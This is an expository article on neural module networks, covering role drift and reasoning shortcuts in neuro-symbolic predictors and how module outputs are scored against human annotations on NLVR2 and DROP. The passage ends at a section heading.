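# Whether neural modules arranged by explicit programs stay faithful to their assigned roles

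## Programs made of neural modules, and what faithfulness to a role means

A neural module network (NMN) answers questions using several small neural networks, called modules, and an explicit program that connects them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training tunes on examples. Each module is named for its job, such as `find`, `filter` or `count`. The program specifies which modules run, in what order, and which modules' outputs each one uses. Every question gets its own program, which looks like a step-by-step account of how the system reached its answer.

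A program explains how the model reached its answer only if each module does the job it is named for. Training usually rewards only the final answer, which is called end-task supervision, so a module can learn a different job while the answers stay right. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked each module for this problem, whereas earlier work had mostly inspected a few examples by eye.

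### From a sentence to an answer

The task is to decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of an image. The sentence comes from NLVR2, a dataset introduced in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). In each of its 107,292 examples, a system must judge whether a human-written sentence is true of a pair of photographs, but one photograph is enough here.

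An NMN has two main parts. The parser turns the sentence into a program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Read from the inside out, the program finds the dogs and counts them. It finds the dogs again, keeps the black ones and counts those, and checks whether the two numbers match. The executor then runs the program on the picture.

Before any module runs, an object detector draws boxes around things in the picture (36 boxes per image in the system of Subramanian and colleagues). A large pretrained network called LXMERT then turns the words and the boxes into vectors, which are lists of numbers. `find[dogs]` combines the vector for "dogs" with the vector of each box and gives every box a probability of belonging in the output. `filter[black]` takes those probabilities, computes a similar score for "black", and multiplies the two values for each box. The simplest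 `count` that Subramanian and colleagues tried adds up the probabilities and uses the sum as the centre of a bell curve over possible counts. `equal` computes the chance that two counts match by adding up the chances that both are 0, both are 1, and so on up to 72.

For a picture with a black dog, a brown dog and a sofa, a `find` module that works as intended might give the three boxes 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, which sum to about 2. If the scores for "black" are 0.99, 0.03 and 0.40, `filter` outputs roughly 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01, which sum to about 1. The sums differ, so `equal` returns a probability near zero and the system correctly answers False.

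Every step here is a smooth function, and that is what makes training possible. The training procedure compares the final probability with the right answer and works backwards through the program, computing how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Write fᵢ for the probability that `find` gives box i, and gᵢ for its score for "black". With the adding-up version of `count`, the gap between the two counts is

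Σ fᵢ − Σ fᵢgᵢ = Σ fᵢ(1 − gᵢ).

Suppose the right answer is False and the network leaned towards True. Training then adjusts the network to widen the gap, which it can do in two ways. It can raise fᵢ, the `find` probability of a box, which helps in proportion to 1 − gᵢ and so matters most for boxes that do not score as black. It can also lower gᵢ, the "black" score, which helps in proportion to fᵢ and so matters most for boxes that `find` has already picked out. Neither change depends on whether the box contains a dog. A brown sofa would widen the gap as well as a brown dog does, and only other pictures and sentences can rule the sofa out.

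### When one module absorbs another's work

In the basic failure, one module performs two steps. `find[dogs]` returns only the black dogs, so `filter[black]` has nothing left to remove and passes its input along unchanged.

`find` could do this even though the program gives it only the word "dogs", because LXMERT processes the whole sentence before it produces a vector for any single word. The vector for "dogs" is therefore a contextualised representation, which also carries information about the surrounding words, including "black". Subramanian and colleagues make the same point with "red car", where a `find` that attends only to "car" may still learn to locate red cars.

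A complete collapse would make the system answer True to this sentence every time, because the two counts would always match. That answer is right when every dog in the picture is black, but in the picture with the brown dog both counts come out at one and the answer should be False. The dogs program exposes this failure fairly readily because it uses the output of `find` twice, once with the filter and once without.

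Other programs lack this protection. The program for "There are two black dogs" is just `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, and a `find` that picks out only the black dogs by itself gives the right count on every picture. The dogs program can also give the right answer despite partial collapse. In the example that Subramanian and colleagues illustrate, their basic network correctly answers False although its `find` has missed one of the dogs. The two branches must still have differed, or the answer would have been True.

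The system can also judge this sentence correctly on every picture when neither module performs its assigned role. Suppose `find[dogs]` returns only the dogs that are *not* black, and `filter[black]` returns nothing. The second count is then always zero, and the first is zero exactly when every dog is black, so the answer is always right. Training on many kinds of sentences would discourage this arrangement, but how strongly is an empirical question.

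### How much of the program to learn

Early versions of these systems differed mainly in which parts were learned and which were fixed by hand. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues used fixed rules to build each program. An off-the-shelf grammar parser analysed the question, and hand-written rules turned the analysis into a layout. Its leaves were `attend` modules, which do the same job as `find`, its inner nodes were modules that shift or merge attention, and its root produced the answer. They trained all the modules together, using only answers as supervision. The group expected each module to learn its role this way, writing that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". Its follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), also trained the choice of layout, still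 from answers alone.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, dropped the grammar parser. A recurrent network writes the layout, first by imitating layouts from an expert and then by trial and error. Since a layout is a discrete choice, the error cannot flow back through it smoothly, so the training signal has two terms:

∇L ≈ L̃ · ∇log p(layout | question) + ∇L̃,

where L̃ is the error on the answer under one sampled layout. The first term makes a layout less likely when it led to a large error, and the second adjusts the modules inside it. `and` and `or` are fixed formulas (the minimum and the maximum of two attention maps) and most of the other modules are learned. Three of the 2015 authors were on this paper as well, and the tone about roles had changed. A module, they now wrote, is "merely a function with parameters", and they did not restrict its behaviour during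 training. The names describe what a module could potentially do.

The main testbed by then was *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which has 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes and about a million generated questions, each with the program that correctly answers it. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) used this dataset to train both the program generator and the behaviour of every module. People chose only the list of function names and one generic design shared by almost all modules. The generator needed some correct programs to start from, and accuracy reached 88.6% with 9,000 of them and 95.4% with 18,000. Each module's interface, meaning what it passes to the next module, is a full feature map, a large grid of numbers, whereas the interface in the dogs example is one probability per box. A feature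 map leaves a lot of room for information that the module's role does not call for. Stack-NMN followed a year later. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), it replaced the hard choice of layout with a soft one so that the training error could pass back through the whole model.

Some later work returned to fixed modules. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) used one neural network to turn the image into a table of objects with shape, size, colour, material and position, and another to turn the question into a program. Ordinary Python functions then ran the program on the table. A `filter` written this way cannot drift from its role, because it has no parameters. The system reached 99.8% on CLEVR starting from only 270 annotated programs, though the network that read the images needed training images with labelled objects.

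*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for labels on object properties. Its executor is also fixed, but it works with a probability for each object, so the training error can pass back through it to the neural networks. Subramanian and colleagues later used the same format for their boxes. The model learns a vector for each concept, such as "cube" or "red", from questions and answers, and an object counts as a cube to the degree that its own vector resembles the cube vector. The detector that proposes the objects is trained separately on 4,000 images with labelled boxes. Systems in which a network predicts concepts and fixed rules derive the answer are called neuro-symbolic predictors. The fixed rules ensure that `filter` and `count` perform their assigned roles, but they don't determine what the concepts mean. A wrong assignment of meanings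 that still gives right answers is called a reasoning shortcut.

More recent systems mostly call pretrained models. In visual programming, a language model writes code that calls pretrained vision models. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) classes two such systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, as recent progress in module networks. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from there to single vision-language models that plan and look at images by themselves. Trainable module networks are thus an older design, but they remain useful for studying whether modules stay faithful to their roles, because every role has a name and every intermediate output can be inspected.

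### Three things "faithful" can mean

People who call such a system faithful may have any of three properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

Faithfulness can mean that each module's output is correct for its role. Subramanian and colleagues call this module-wise faithfulness: `find[dogs]` should give high probability to the boxes that a person would mark as dogs and low probability to the rest. They supply the correct program when they measure it, so that a parser's mistakes do not count against the modules. They also ran the test on text, using DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 96,000 crowdsourced questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions require operations such as counting, sorting or arithmetic. On this dataset, `find[touchdown]` should pick out every touchdown in a match report, even when the question is only about the longest one.

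Another question is whether the final answer depends on the module's output as the program specifies. `find` could mark every dog correctly while `count` took its number from somewhere else. The direct test is to change the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, did this with twelve language models that fill in a checklist or similar structure before giving a verdict. In their tasks, a fixed rule determines the verdict from the structure, so each edit has exactly one correct consequence. On a fact-checking benchmark, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after an edit only about 49% of the time. The problem largely went away when an external tool computed the verdict from the structure. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They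 Say?* (2026), on models that turn images into actions, reserves the term mechanistic faithfulness for this causal property and contrasts it with behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the written steps alone.

Module networks have an advantage here. In the dogs program, `equal` is a fixed formula whose only inputs are the two counts, so the answer has to go through them, much as with the external tool. The guarantee is weaker for modules further down the program. One version of `count` that Subramanian and colleagues tested also receives the visual features of the boxes, so it can do part of the finding and filtering itself. The original network of Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' answer with the prediction of a separate network that read only the question, so an answer could bypass the program entirely. The separate network helped it guess "brown" for the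 colour of a bear when the picture was poor.

The remaining property is whether the program is right for the question. Suppose the parser had turned "All the dogs are black" into `exist(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, which asks whether there is a black dog. This program gives the correct answer for any picture with a single dog, and every module can perform its role perfectly. Yi and colleagues found that the 2017 model with learned programs and learned modules tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the correct answer. When trained with 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered only about half of the correct programs.

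Most of the evidence on module networks concerns the first property, correct outputs, and it is usually reported as scores, seldom as a yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be graded in this way. An explanation only approximates what a model does, so the two will always differ on some input, and finding one such input proves little. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. They also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other, and this applies to programs of named modules, whose design amounts to such a claim.

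Jacovi and Goldberg also say that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because labels record what people think a model *should* do rather than what it does. Scoring `find[dogs]` against boxes drawn by people breaks this rule. That seems defensible for named modules, since a module's name is a claim about what its output will contain, and the labels test that claim. The warning still applies in one respect, because a low score does not show whether a module is doing another job or doing its own job badly.

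### Drift and inability

Role drift occurs when a module comes to compute something other than its assigned role while the system still answers well. The `find[dogs]` that returns only black dogs is an example. Drift differs from inability, in which a module computes its assigned role poorly. In the tests of Subramanian and colleagues, `find[dogs]` scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 and `find` for safety pins scored 0.05. Dogs are common in NLVR2 and safety pins are rare, so most of that difference is more likely due to a lack of training examples than to drift. The detector also accounts for some of the shortfall, because `find` cannot select a safety pin if the detector never draws a box around it. Even perfect modules, limited to the detector's boxes, would have averaged 0.89.

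More pictures of safety pins should help a module that cannot recognise them, but more examples of the same kind may not fix drift, because the system already answers those examples correctly and there is almost no error left to correct the module.

The two faults also produce different outputs if the picture with the brown dog stays the same but the sentence changes to "All the dogs are asleep". A `find[dogs]` that cannot recognise brown dogs will miss the brown one again. One that also does the work of `filter[black]` may well return the brown dog now, because "black" is no longer in the sentence, but it may start to miss whichever dog is awake.

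## Theory: why correct answers do not fix what the modules mean

Researchers have proved that a neuro-symbolic predictor can learn the wrong concepts even from unlimited clean data. These predictors are simpler than NMNs because training changes only the network that reads the input. If that network's output can lose its intended meaning even when every later step is fixed and correct, training those steps too is unlikely to prevent this.

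Much of the theory comes from a group centred on the University of Trento. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defined reasoning shortcuts and showed how to count them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) brings together later results.

### Why perfect data can leave the concepts open

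A neuro-symbolic predictor consists of two functions. The concept extractor f takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a list of concept values called a concept vector. The inference layer β takes a concept vector and returns an answer. The extractor that returns the true concept vector is denoted f*, and the true rule is denoted β*. Real extractors return probabilities, but the argument is easier to follow if f always returns a single concept vector.

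Training on answers rewards a predictor only for getting β(f(x)) right. The correct answer is β*(f*(x)), so a predictor reaches the best possible score exactly when

β(f(x)) = β*(f*(x)) for every training input x.

This condition doesn't require f to equal f*. Suppose the predictor uses the true rule, so that β = β*, and two different concept vectors, c and c′, lead to the same answer. Suppose also that c occurs in the training data. An extractor f could return c′ wherever f* returns c and match f* everywhere else. The predictor would still answer every input correctly, because β*(c′) = β*(c). So f gets the best possible score even though it returns the wrong concept vector for every input that shows c.

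The two extractors give the same answer on every input, so more data from the same source cannot distinguish them, even if the data are noise-free. Marconato and colleagues point out that this is easy to overlook, because a symbol in an ordinary logic program means what the programmer named it to mean. In a trained predictor, however, the name `red_light` does not constrain what the network detects.

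### Learning digits from their sums

The standard small example trains a system on pairs of handwritten digit images labeled only with their sums. One digit reader processes each image separately and can return any value from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule adds the two values. The training set has two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5.

Write r(4) for the value that the reader gives to images of a 4, and so on. The training data then require

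r(4) + r(5) = 9 and r(3) + r(2) = 5.

The first equation has ten solutions, since r(4) can be anything from 0 to 9, and the second has six. The reader can therefore assign values to the four digits in 60 ways that fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. In one of the wrong assignments, it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

Adding a third example, 4 + 2 = 6, to the training set links the two equations, so r(2) determines the other values, with r(3) = 5 − r(2), r(4) = 6 − r(2) and r(5) = 3 + r(2). Six assignments remain, one for each value of r(2) from 0 to 5. A fourth example, 4 + 4 = 8, forces r(4) to be 4, which leaves only the intended assignment.

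| Training sums | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| 4+5=9, 3+2=5 | 60 |
| the same, and 4+2=6 | 6 |
| the same, and 4+4=8 | 1 |

Both additions were necessary. Without 4 + 2 = 6, the example 4 + 4 = 8 would have fixed the readings of 4 and 5 but left six possibilities for 2 and 3.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Better data solved the digit problem, but that fix isn't always possible. Marconato and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light and may otherwise go, which simplifies a real driving dataset called BDD-OIA. There are two yes-or-no concepts, and three of their four combinations mean "stop": a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together.

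Suppose a car must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. An extractor that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still makes the car stop in all the right places, and so does one that swaps the two concepts. Neither would ever give a wrong answer, even if the training set contained every combination of pedestrians and lights many times over. Each of the three "stop" combinations can be reported as any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit complete data, and only one of them is correct.

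The car drives correctly under this rule, so the mistake matters only when someone uses the concepts for another task. If an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights reuses the extractor, it may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

The same symmetry can arise in a module network. The program for "Is there a dog or a cat?" might be `exist(or(find[dog], find[cat]))`. If the words "dog" and "cat" only appeared together in questions of this form, `find[dog]` could return the cats and `find[cat]` the dogs, and every answer would still be correct. Questions about dogs alone would break the symmetry.

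### Counting shortcuts, and what produces them

The same kind of count works for any task with fixed rules. Let g be a true concept vector and let α(g) be the vector that the extractor reports for it. The intended α leaves every vector unchanged. Any other α that preserves all the answers is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is

#{α in A : β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data} − 1,

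where A is the set of all maps that the extractor can learn. This counts deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor always gives the same report for the same true concepts. An extractor can also hedge, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each. For predictors that use probabilistic logic, every hedging shortcut is a mixture of deterministic ones (given the assumptions discussed at the end of this section), so a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all.

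If the data are complete and the extractor can learn any map, each answer that fits M concept vectors multiplies the number of maps that give correct answers by M to the power M. For example, the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each answer fits two vectors, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 such maps, 15 of which are shortcuts. For the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), each answer fits four vectors, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps.

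Marconato and colleagues (2023) trace shortcuts to four causes, each of which corresponds to a part of the formula.

The rules determine β*. When two bits are combined as 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four concept vectors gives a different answer, so correct answers guarantee correct concepts. Combining the same bits with "or" gives the same answer for three of the four vectors, as in the driving example.

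The training data determine which vectors g the map has to get right. The training set of the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark has only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. The rule is still addition, which causes no problem when the data are complete, but the missing pairs allow the even and odd digits to exchange meanings.

The training loss determines which maps count as optimal. If the system must also reconstruct its input from the concepts, it can no longer give two different inputs the same concept vector. For three-bit parity, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) calculates that this requirement reduces the 65,536 optimal maps to 4! × 4! = 576. In the digit example with two sums, it would reduce 60 assignments to 36. The remaining assignments give different digits different values, but mostly the wrong ones.

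The family of learnable functions determines A. If the same reader handles each bit of the two-bit XOR separately, only one of the 15 shortcuts remains, the one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) measured how often training leads to a shortcut, which a count of possible shortcuts doesn't show. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on three-bit parity and on digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data, and kept 30 nearly optimal models of each kind for each task. Every parity model had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the kind of predictor. The concept extractors took in all the inputs at once. This matters a great deal for addition, because an extractor that sees both digits can report 3 and 6 for a 4 and a 5, even though it reads a 4 differently in other pairs.

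### When answers are enough

Positive results exist for systems that read each part of the input separately with the same network. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a condition on the rules under which learning from answers also teaches the concepts. They call it M-unambiguity, and the 2026 overview calls it k-unambiguity, where k is the number of inputs. A rule is k-unambiguous if k copies of one concept value never give the same answer as k copies of another:

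β*(c, c, …, c) ≠ β*(c′, c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

Addition of two digits passes, because c + c = 2c is different for every c. The XOR of two bits fails, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. Three-bit parity passes, because three zeros contain an even number of ones and three ones contain an odd number. These results match the effect of a shared reader that flips every bit, which leaves the XOR of two bits unchanged but changes the parity of three.

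Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn image shows c and the reader reads it as c′. If the k images are drawn independently, this happens for all of them with probability pᵏ. The rule then receives k copies of c′ instead of k copies of c, and by the condition its answer is wrong. The error rate on answers is therefore at least pᵏ, so p is at most the k-th root of that error rate.

Because of the root, the guarantee weakens as the number of inputs, k, grows. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the bound on a particular confusion is 1 in 100 for two inputs but 1 in 10 for four. The number of training examples needed to guarantee a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so with two inputs, halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. If the rule fails the condition, there is no such bound, and a reader can misidentify every concept even when all the answers are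 correct.

That is a worst-case statement. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) notes that individual training runs can still succeed when the condition fails, which fits with reports that only some random starting points lead to the right concepts. The guarantee also depends on the data, because the argument needs examples in which all k images show the same concept. The two-example digit set had none until 4 + 4 = 8 was added.

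For extractors that can learn any function of the whole input, correct answers guarantee much less. Marconato and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues. If even one answer in the data fits more than one concept vector, an extractor can have zero loss on answers and arbitrarily high loss on concepts, because it can be arbitrarily confident in the wrong concepts.

### Checking a task for shortcuts before training

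Since shortcuts depend on the rules and the data, one could in principle look for them before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each of the network's outputs is assigned a concept and the training examples are the constraints. The task is free of shortcuts if exactly one assignment satisfies all the constraints. Their theorems mostly consider one-to-one assignments, in which every concept belongs to exactly one output.

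One simple test for shortcuts is to check whether any two concepts can be swapped, as "pedestrian" and "red light" can. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two concept values never turns a valid assignment into another valid one. Every shortcut-free task with one-to-one assignments has this property, but so do some tasks with shortcuts.

Their counterexample has three outputs and the values 0, 1 and 2. The second output must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values breaks a constraint. For instance, swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), where 0 does not follow 1. But shifting every value up by one gives (1, 2, 0), which satisfies both constraints, and shifting again gives (2, 0, 1), which also does. So checking only pairs of concepts for confusion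 can miss a shortcut that involves three.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can do it in polynomial time for all tasks unless P = NP. Verifying a given shortcut is easy, since one only has to check it against the constraints. The proof translates any logical formula into a learning task whose shortcuts correspond one for one to the ways of making the formula true, so a fast test for whether a task has shortcuts would also be a fast test for whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them, from a given list of candidates, is NP-hard.

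These are worst cases too, and the authors' search program took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. It stopped after 10,000 assignments. Without the one-to-one requirement, all eight tasks had shortcuts, and four of them reached the limit, including both driving tasks. With the requirement, two tasks had none. (For the four tasks that don't use digits, they worked from two to eight made-up examples each, so more training data could lower the counts.)

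The one-to-one requirement is strong, because ordinary training does not impose it. MNIST-Half, one of the two tasks where the requirement helps, has the sums 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6, with values from 0 to 4. Its only one-to-one solution is the intended one. But a network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, also gets every sum right. A certificate that assumes one-to-one assignments therefore gives little assurance about a network that can merge two concepts.

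### When the later modules are learned too

In an NMN, `find` may pass its output to a `count` or `relate` module that is also learning. The theorems about fixed rules then don't apply directly, but the basic argument is simpler. Suppose one learned module computes h₁ and the next computes h₂, so together they compute h₂(h₁(x)). If the first module instead outputs T(h₁(x)), where T is any reversible transformation, and the second undoes T before applying h₂, the answer is the same on every input, including inputs not seen in training. For example, `find` could mark everything except the dogs if `count` learned to count the unmarked boxes.

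Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, developed the theory for one concept extractor followed by one learned inference layer. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts are the true ones, possibly reordered and with their values relabeled, and its inference layer reverses those changes. Renaming alone therefore does not count as a failure. Other optimal solutions are joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the inference layer or both are wrong.

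That definition makes sense for concepts that start out without names, but it is too generous for an NMN, where the program has already named each module and people will read the module's output under that name. Under Bortolotti and colleagues' definition, a `find` that marks everything except the dogs has only renamed its outputs, even though it is wrong on every box when judged by module-wise faithfulness.

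Learning the second step adds many shortcuts, even when renamings are excluded. For the XOR of two bits, which is small enough to count by hand, the extractor and the inference layer can combine in 168 ways that answer every input correctly. Eight of these are renamings, including the intended solution. The other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues report a much larger increase, from 64 shortcuts to about 100,000, for predicting whether the sum of two small digits is odd, a task with more concept values.

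They also give an example in which both parts go wrong together. The task is again to tell whether a sum is odd, but the training set leaves out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can learn to report only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and then subtract the second report from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, all correct. For the missing pairs it gives −1, which isn't an answer at all. When the authors trained a model on this data without any supervision of its concepts, it scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. (The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.)

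A theorem shows that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics, provided that spreading probability across concept vectors with different answers never improves the inference layer's predictions. The experiments broadly agree. On digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts when one network reads each digit separately, most models learned good concepts. On the odd-or-even task and on a small version of CLEVR, every model scored at least 0.90 on answers and below 0.50 on concepts, including one that had the correct rule built in.

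#### What varied programs add

An NMN has an important advantage over the systems in these theorems because it uses the same modules in many programs. Marconato and colleagues (2023) proved that training on several tasks with shared concepts has the same deterministic optima as training on one task that combines all their rules. A map α is therefore an optimum only if it preserves the answers to every task.

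The digit example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose we keep the two original pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, but ask for more than their sums.

| Questions about each pair | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that the sum and product together leave only the intended assignment. A reader that takes 4 for 5 and 5 for 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and the same is true for 3 and 2. Only the comparison determines the order.

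These numbers depend on addition, multiplication and comparison being fixed. If `multiply` were a learned module that appeared only in these two examples, it could learn to return 20 for one pair of readings and 6 for the other, whatever those readings were, so the product would not rule out any readings. A new program therefore helps most when it combines modules that other programs already constrain. A program with a new learned module adds a question, but also a function that can adapt to wrong inputs.

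Fixed modules help for the same reason. In the 2017 system of Hu and colleagues, `and` takes the minimum of two attention maps. Suppose every `find` marked the boxes it should leave out, and `count` had learned to count the unmarked boxes. For a question about black dogs, `and` would mark only the boxes containing neither a dog nor anything black, so `count` would count everything that is a dog *or* black. Training on questions with `and` would penalise this inversion. The full feature maps in the system of Johnson and colleagues leave far more room for modules to learn a shared encoding that doesn't match their assigned roles.

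All of this assumes that a module is the same function in every program. A `find` that receives contextualised representations can in effect be a different function for each sentence. In the formula, each program then has its own α, which has to satisfy only that program, instead of sharing one α that must satisfy them all. Reusing the module therefore does much less to expose a shortcut. Context also undermines the k-unambiguity results, which assume that the network reads each part of the input separately, whereas LXMERT reads the parts together.

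Nobody has yet used these arguments to calculate a count for a full NMN, with dozens of modules and thousands of programs. We can use them to tell which designs leave more room for drift, but not how much drift to expect.

### What the assumptions hide

The theory assumes that the rules are complete, meaning that the answer depends on the image only through the listed concepts and the rules connecting them are correct. The intended extractor is then always among the best solutions, though others may score equally well. The assumption can fail in an NMN. If the object detector misses one of two dogs, a perfectly faithful `find` leads to a count of one and a wrong answer. Training then rewards some module for raising the count, perhaps by giving a high score to a box that contains no dog. Under incomplete rules, drift can therefore score better than faithfulness, which is a worse problem than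 the one in the shortcut theorems, where unintended solutions only match the intended one.

Another assumption is that each image has definite concepts and each concept vector has a single correct answer. This fits digits and rendered shapes better than photographs, where people may disagree about whether a dark brown dog is black. Marconato and colleagues (2023) show that when answers are uncertain, removing the deterministic shortcuts is not guaranteed to remove them all, because the best solution may be a mixture of concept assignments none of which is optimal by itself.

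Most of the counting results also assume that the extractor can learn any function, which treats all 60 digit assignments as equally available. But real networks learn some functions more readily than others. Bortolotti and colleagues found that their models tended to merge concepts that the answers didn't require them to separate, which they attribute to a bias towards simple solutions. Pretraining may counteract this bias. A network that has matched huge numbers of pictures with captions has probably learned to tell dogs from sofas. Marconato and colleagues expect this to rule out some shortcuts, though they also cite studies in which such models misidentify basic visual concepts. A `find` module built on LXMERT is likely to learn to mark dogs for the word "dogs" much more easily than to mark sofas. Pretraining does less to prevent it from marking only the black dogs, because the word "black"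 is also in the sentence.

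## Scoring module outputs against human annotations

The theory shows that modules can drift from their assigned roles, but not how far they drift in practice. Subramanian and colleagues measured this for photographs (NLVR2) and text (DROP) in what is still the main direct test. They had people annotate what each module in a program should output, then compared these annotations with the outputs of trained NMNs.

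### How the scores work

For the image test, experts annotated 536 examples from NLVR2's development set, which is held out from training. They drew the boxes that each `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` module in an example's program should return. `with-relation` keeps the objects in one set that have some relation to objects in another, such as the dogs that are on sofas. `relocate` moves from one set of objects to a related set, such as from dogs to their tongues. The NMN received a ready-made program for every sentence and the words that each module should attend to.

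A module can only choose among the detector's boxes, which rarely coincide with boxes drawn by hand. Two boxes therefore count as a match if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. A module selects a box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5. Precision is the fraction of selected boxes that match a hand-drawn box, and recall is the fraction of hand-drawn boxes that match a selected one. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

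Suppose the annotator drew boxes around two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selected three boxes on the first dog and one on the sofa. Three of the four selected boxes are on a dog, so precision is 0.75. They cover one of the two dogs, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.6.

For the text test, the team labelled 215 DROP questions with programs and with the stretches of the passage, called spans, that each module should pick out. A text module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Its score is

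I = −Σᵢ ln(probability that the module puts on span i),

so lower is better. Suppose a match report mentions three touchdowns. A `find[touchdown]` that puts a third of its probability on each scores 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. One that puts 98% on the longest touchdown and 1% on each of the others scores about 9.2. If `find` wastes half its probability on irrelevant words but divides the rest evenly, it scores about 5.4. Leaving out a touchdown therefore costs much more than including something irrelevant.

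The text scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a score of 6.5 does not by itself show how close a model is to perfect. With N correct spans, the best (lowest) possible score is N × ln N, which is above zero whenever there are two or more. The scores also have no upper limit. A module that gives a correct span a probability of one in a million adds almost 14 to its score, so a few confident misses can dominate an average.

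### What the image modules returned

The table gives the results for six versions of the image system. Precision, recall and F1 cover all four kinds of annotated module.

| Version | Answer accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
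| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | – | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first version has the most accurate answers but by far the least faithful modules. LXMERT, trained on the same examples without modules, reached 71.7%, so the program structure barely reduced accuracy here. However, it also revealed very little about what the network was doing.

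The Layer-count modules have an F1 of 0.11, despite a precision and recall of 0.39, because each figure is an average over examples. An example gets a good F1 only if its precision and recall are both good, so these modules must often have had one without the other. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the boxes instead, only about 7% of the boxes these modules selected were correct.

Some of the bad outputs come from examples that the system also answered wrongly, which would not be drift in the strict sense, but these can't explain much of the result. If accuracy on the annotated examples was close to the overall 71.2%, the average F1 on correctly answered examples was at most about 0.15, even if every wrongly answered example scored zero. Some correct answers will have been lucky guesses, since there are only two possible answers. Still, the system usually reached its right answers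 without the intermediate results that its programs describe.

#### A count module that can see the picture

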